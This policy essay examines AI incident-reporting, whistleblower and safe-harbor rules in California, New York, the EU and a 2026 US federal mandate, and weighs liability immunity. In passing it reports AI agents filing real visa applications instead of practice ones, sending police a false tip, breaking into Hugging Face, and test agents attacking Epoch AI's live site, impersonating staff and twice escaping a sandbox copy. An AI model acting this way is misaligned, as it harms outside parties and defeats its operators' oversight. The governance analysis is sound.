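California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency and incident-reporting laws for the most capable AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind California's law as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving officials the power to check.

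California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A company that had published a careful 4% estimate before a disaster could use the good-faith exception to defend itself. But the law doesn't encourage companies to give estimates, because a company that says only that a catastrophe "cannot be ruled out" is almost never making a false statement.

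SB 53 deals with omissions by listing what companies must disclose. For example, they must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what they removed and why. The public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, but the law doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce the same facts in a lawsuit.

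SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe the company has broken the act or its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. An engineer outside safety work who notices the same danger must rely on broader state laws, which mostly cover suspected lawbreaking. The act also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

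The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the main exception covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law therefore leaves out most near misses, which the aviation systems were built to collect.

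Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law more closely, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for false statements or missing reports can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower protection of its own, though New York's general labor law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

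Most leading developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but Meta refused. Signatories report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests.

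The code comes closer than the American laws to requiring graded probabilities. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words, so a company could comply by writing "low". Most of this material goes to regulators, who have a duty to protect trade secrets. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified European authorities about Hugging Face, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another.

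### The federal mandate of October 2026

The US government became stricter after Anthropic reported several incidents in early October. One model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form but instead used the real State Department website, where it filed 20 visa applications. Another sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published a statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI. It ordered all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, a process it called "not optional."

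The statement set no penalty and named no law that would allow one. It didn't promise companies confidentiality or protect employees. Existing law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency, but the statement didn't define how much a company could leave out. A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published explicitly voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists notifying the government as one of ten recommended practices.

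The guidance at least specifies what companies might report. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not they affect outsiders. It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Both definitions are broader than California's.

What happened to Anthropic shows why a company might hesitate to report incidents voluntarily. Anthropic found the incidents itself and reported them, and the task force then publicly called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Five days later, the FTC, whose chair is one of the task force's leaders, sent Anthropic its demand for documents. Nobody has shown that the FTC relied on Anthropic's report, but other companies' lawyers would notice that the demand came after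 it.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, reports that the task force told agencies in mid-November that older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information. A White House memo dated December 7 then asked agencies to spend 12 months encouraging voluntary reports of cyber threats and to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, adds that companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported.

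Combining a threat against silence with protection for speaking is roughly the approach the model supports, but the protection has large gaps. Federal agencies can promise leniency only on their own behalf, so state attorneys general and injured people could still sue. The memo concerns cyber threats, so it may not cover an AI model that fills in the wrong visa form. Companies also can't be sure how long such promises will last. A 2015 law shielded companies that shared cyber threat data with the government. Stan reports that its protections lapsed in January, while Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, puts their expiry in December.

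Employees could gain more from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a regulatory breach, but a dangerous model may break no law. The bill, as introduced, would also protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and couldn't sign these rights away. A separate House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

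The instruments differ most in what they do for the person or company that speaks up:

| Instrument | False statements | Omissions | Confidentiality | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Fines, with a good-faith exception | Fines for missing disclosures | Incident reports exempt from records requests | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks |
| RAISE Act | Fines | Fines for missing reports | Allows some redactions | Relies on general state law |
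| EU act and code | Fines for misleading regulators | Fines for incomplete answers | Regulators protect trade secrets | EU law and a promise by signatories |
| October mandate | Relies on general criminal law | Demands disclosure but sets no penalty | None promised | No protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Not covered | Not covered | Voids waivers of whistleblowers' rights | Reinstatement and double back pay |

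None of these instruments gives a company's candid report the protection that a hospital's error analysis has.

### Promises to employees and outside testers

Companies can protect their staff without waiting for a law. Anthropic's anti-retaliation policy forbids punishing employees who report suspected breaches of its safety rules in good faith, and the company has promised that non-disparagement clauses won't prevent people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's policy also forbids retaliation.

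These promises respond to a real problem. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that the company fired him that year partly over a memo warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute, and under a company policy the employer rules on complaints against itself unless the employee can go to court.

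An anti-retaliation policy also can't protect people who warn from every penalty. A manager who is tired of false alarms can leave an engineer out of the next interesting project without mentioning the memo. In the model, such a policy might lower the blame for a false alarm from 20 to 10, but the hedge would still be the safest choice for every risk between 1.1% and about 47%. Publicly commending someone for a careful warning that turned out wrong might do more, because colleagues would see that the employer meant what it promised.

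Outside researchers who try to make a model misbehave may break the developer's terms of service, lose access to their accounts or receive a legal demand. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows set rules for disclosing flaws. The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research as computer crime, but that policy doesn't bind companies, and testing whether a model gives harmful advice may not count as security research.

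A developer's promise of safe harbor can't cover harm to somebody else. In October, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026). When Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, they twice found their way back to the real one. Epoch later proposed that testers obtain informed consent, monitor tests while they run and report fully on what happened. A safe harbor could protect only testers who take those three steps.

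### Whether immunity is worth its cost

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a candid account of what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew could help prevent the next incident, but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports, alongside mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious ones.

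Supporters of immunity can cite the Danish controllers as their best evidence. They can add that the public learned of many recent AI incidents only because companies or outsiders chose to reveal them. Fischer and Presta (2026) similarly observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. If companies have that much discretion, the threat of a lawsuit may lead them to disclose less.

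Opponents can reply that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped malpractice damages in the mid-2000s and found that preventable hospital complications gradually became more common than in comparison states. Other evidence conflicts with this, including Frakes and Gruber's finding that patients who couldn't sue military doctors suffered no measurable harm. Still, a legislator can't assume that weakening liability would leave safety unchanged.

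Opponents of immunity can also point to organizations that disclosed problems without it. Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts although nobody required them to, and Anthropic disclosed its contractor gap and its training errors with no promise of protection. Neely thinks Trajectory and Epoch were each certain that the other would publish, and that this did more than any statute to make them candid. That would be an argument for making incidents hard to hide, since a company has much less reason to disclose an incident if it expects nobody else to find out. But Neely concedes that both organizations had reputations to protect and that two reports are little evidence.

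Much of the disagreement about immunity depends on how many more reports it would produce. Suppose an industry has 100 near misses a year. An unreported near miss leads to a later accident 5% of the time, and a reported one only 1% of the time, because other companies fix the same weakness. If companies report 20 of the 100, we should expect 0.2 + 4.0 = 4.2 accidents. If immunity raises the number reported to 70, we should expect 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2. At that reporting rate, immunity would do more harm than good only if it made companies so careless that near misses nearly doubled, to about 191. But if immunity raises the number reported only to 30, an 11% increase in near misses is enough to cancel the benefit.

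Nobody has measured either effect for AI companies. The apology laws show that reducing legal exposure on paper may not reduce it in practice, so companies might not report much more. A pilot of the kind GovAI suggests could compare, before and after protection starts, how many incidents companies report with how many outside evaluators find in the same records. A rise in reports alone could mean either more candor or more incidents.

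This calculation leaves out accident victims. They may need internal records to prove negligence, and a rule that hid those records could leave them without compensation even if it made everyone else safer. This problem is smallest for near misses, because nobody was hurt. It is also smaller if the protection covers only the report and leaves the original logs, test results and witnesses available, as the hospital law does with medical records. The aviation system goes further and excludes accidents from protection altogether.

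Time limits for reporting also need care. The model misled Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic noticed in late September. The police learned of it in early October and complained of a delay of roughly two months. A ten-day limit that started when the company noticed might have protected Anthropic. Such a limit also favors companies that don't look very hard, since they can notice late and still report on time. Lawmakers could reserve the protection for companies that monitor their agents and keep tamper-resistant logs, both of which the federal guidance already recommends.

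A safe harbor for incidents would not protect the forecasts in risk reports. If a company published a 4% risk estimate, SB 53's good-faith exception would protect it against the state, but an injured customer could still quote the figure to show that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using an honest estimate as proof of negligence if the company stated its evidence and took the precautions it promised. The securities safe harbor already protects some forecasts in a similar way. Its history suggests that lawmakers should make protection depend on stating a probability and the evidence for it, because companies otherwise learn to qualify for it by using boilerplate.
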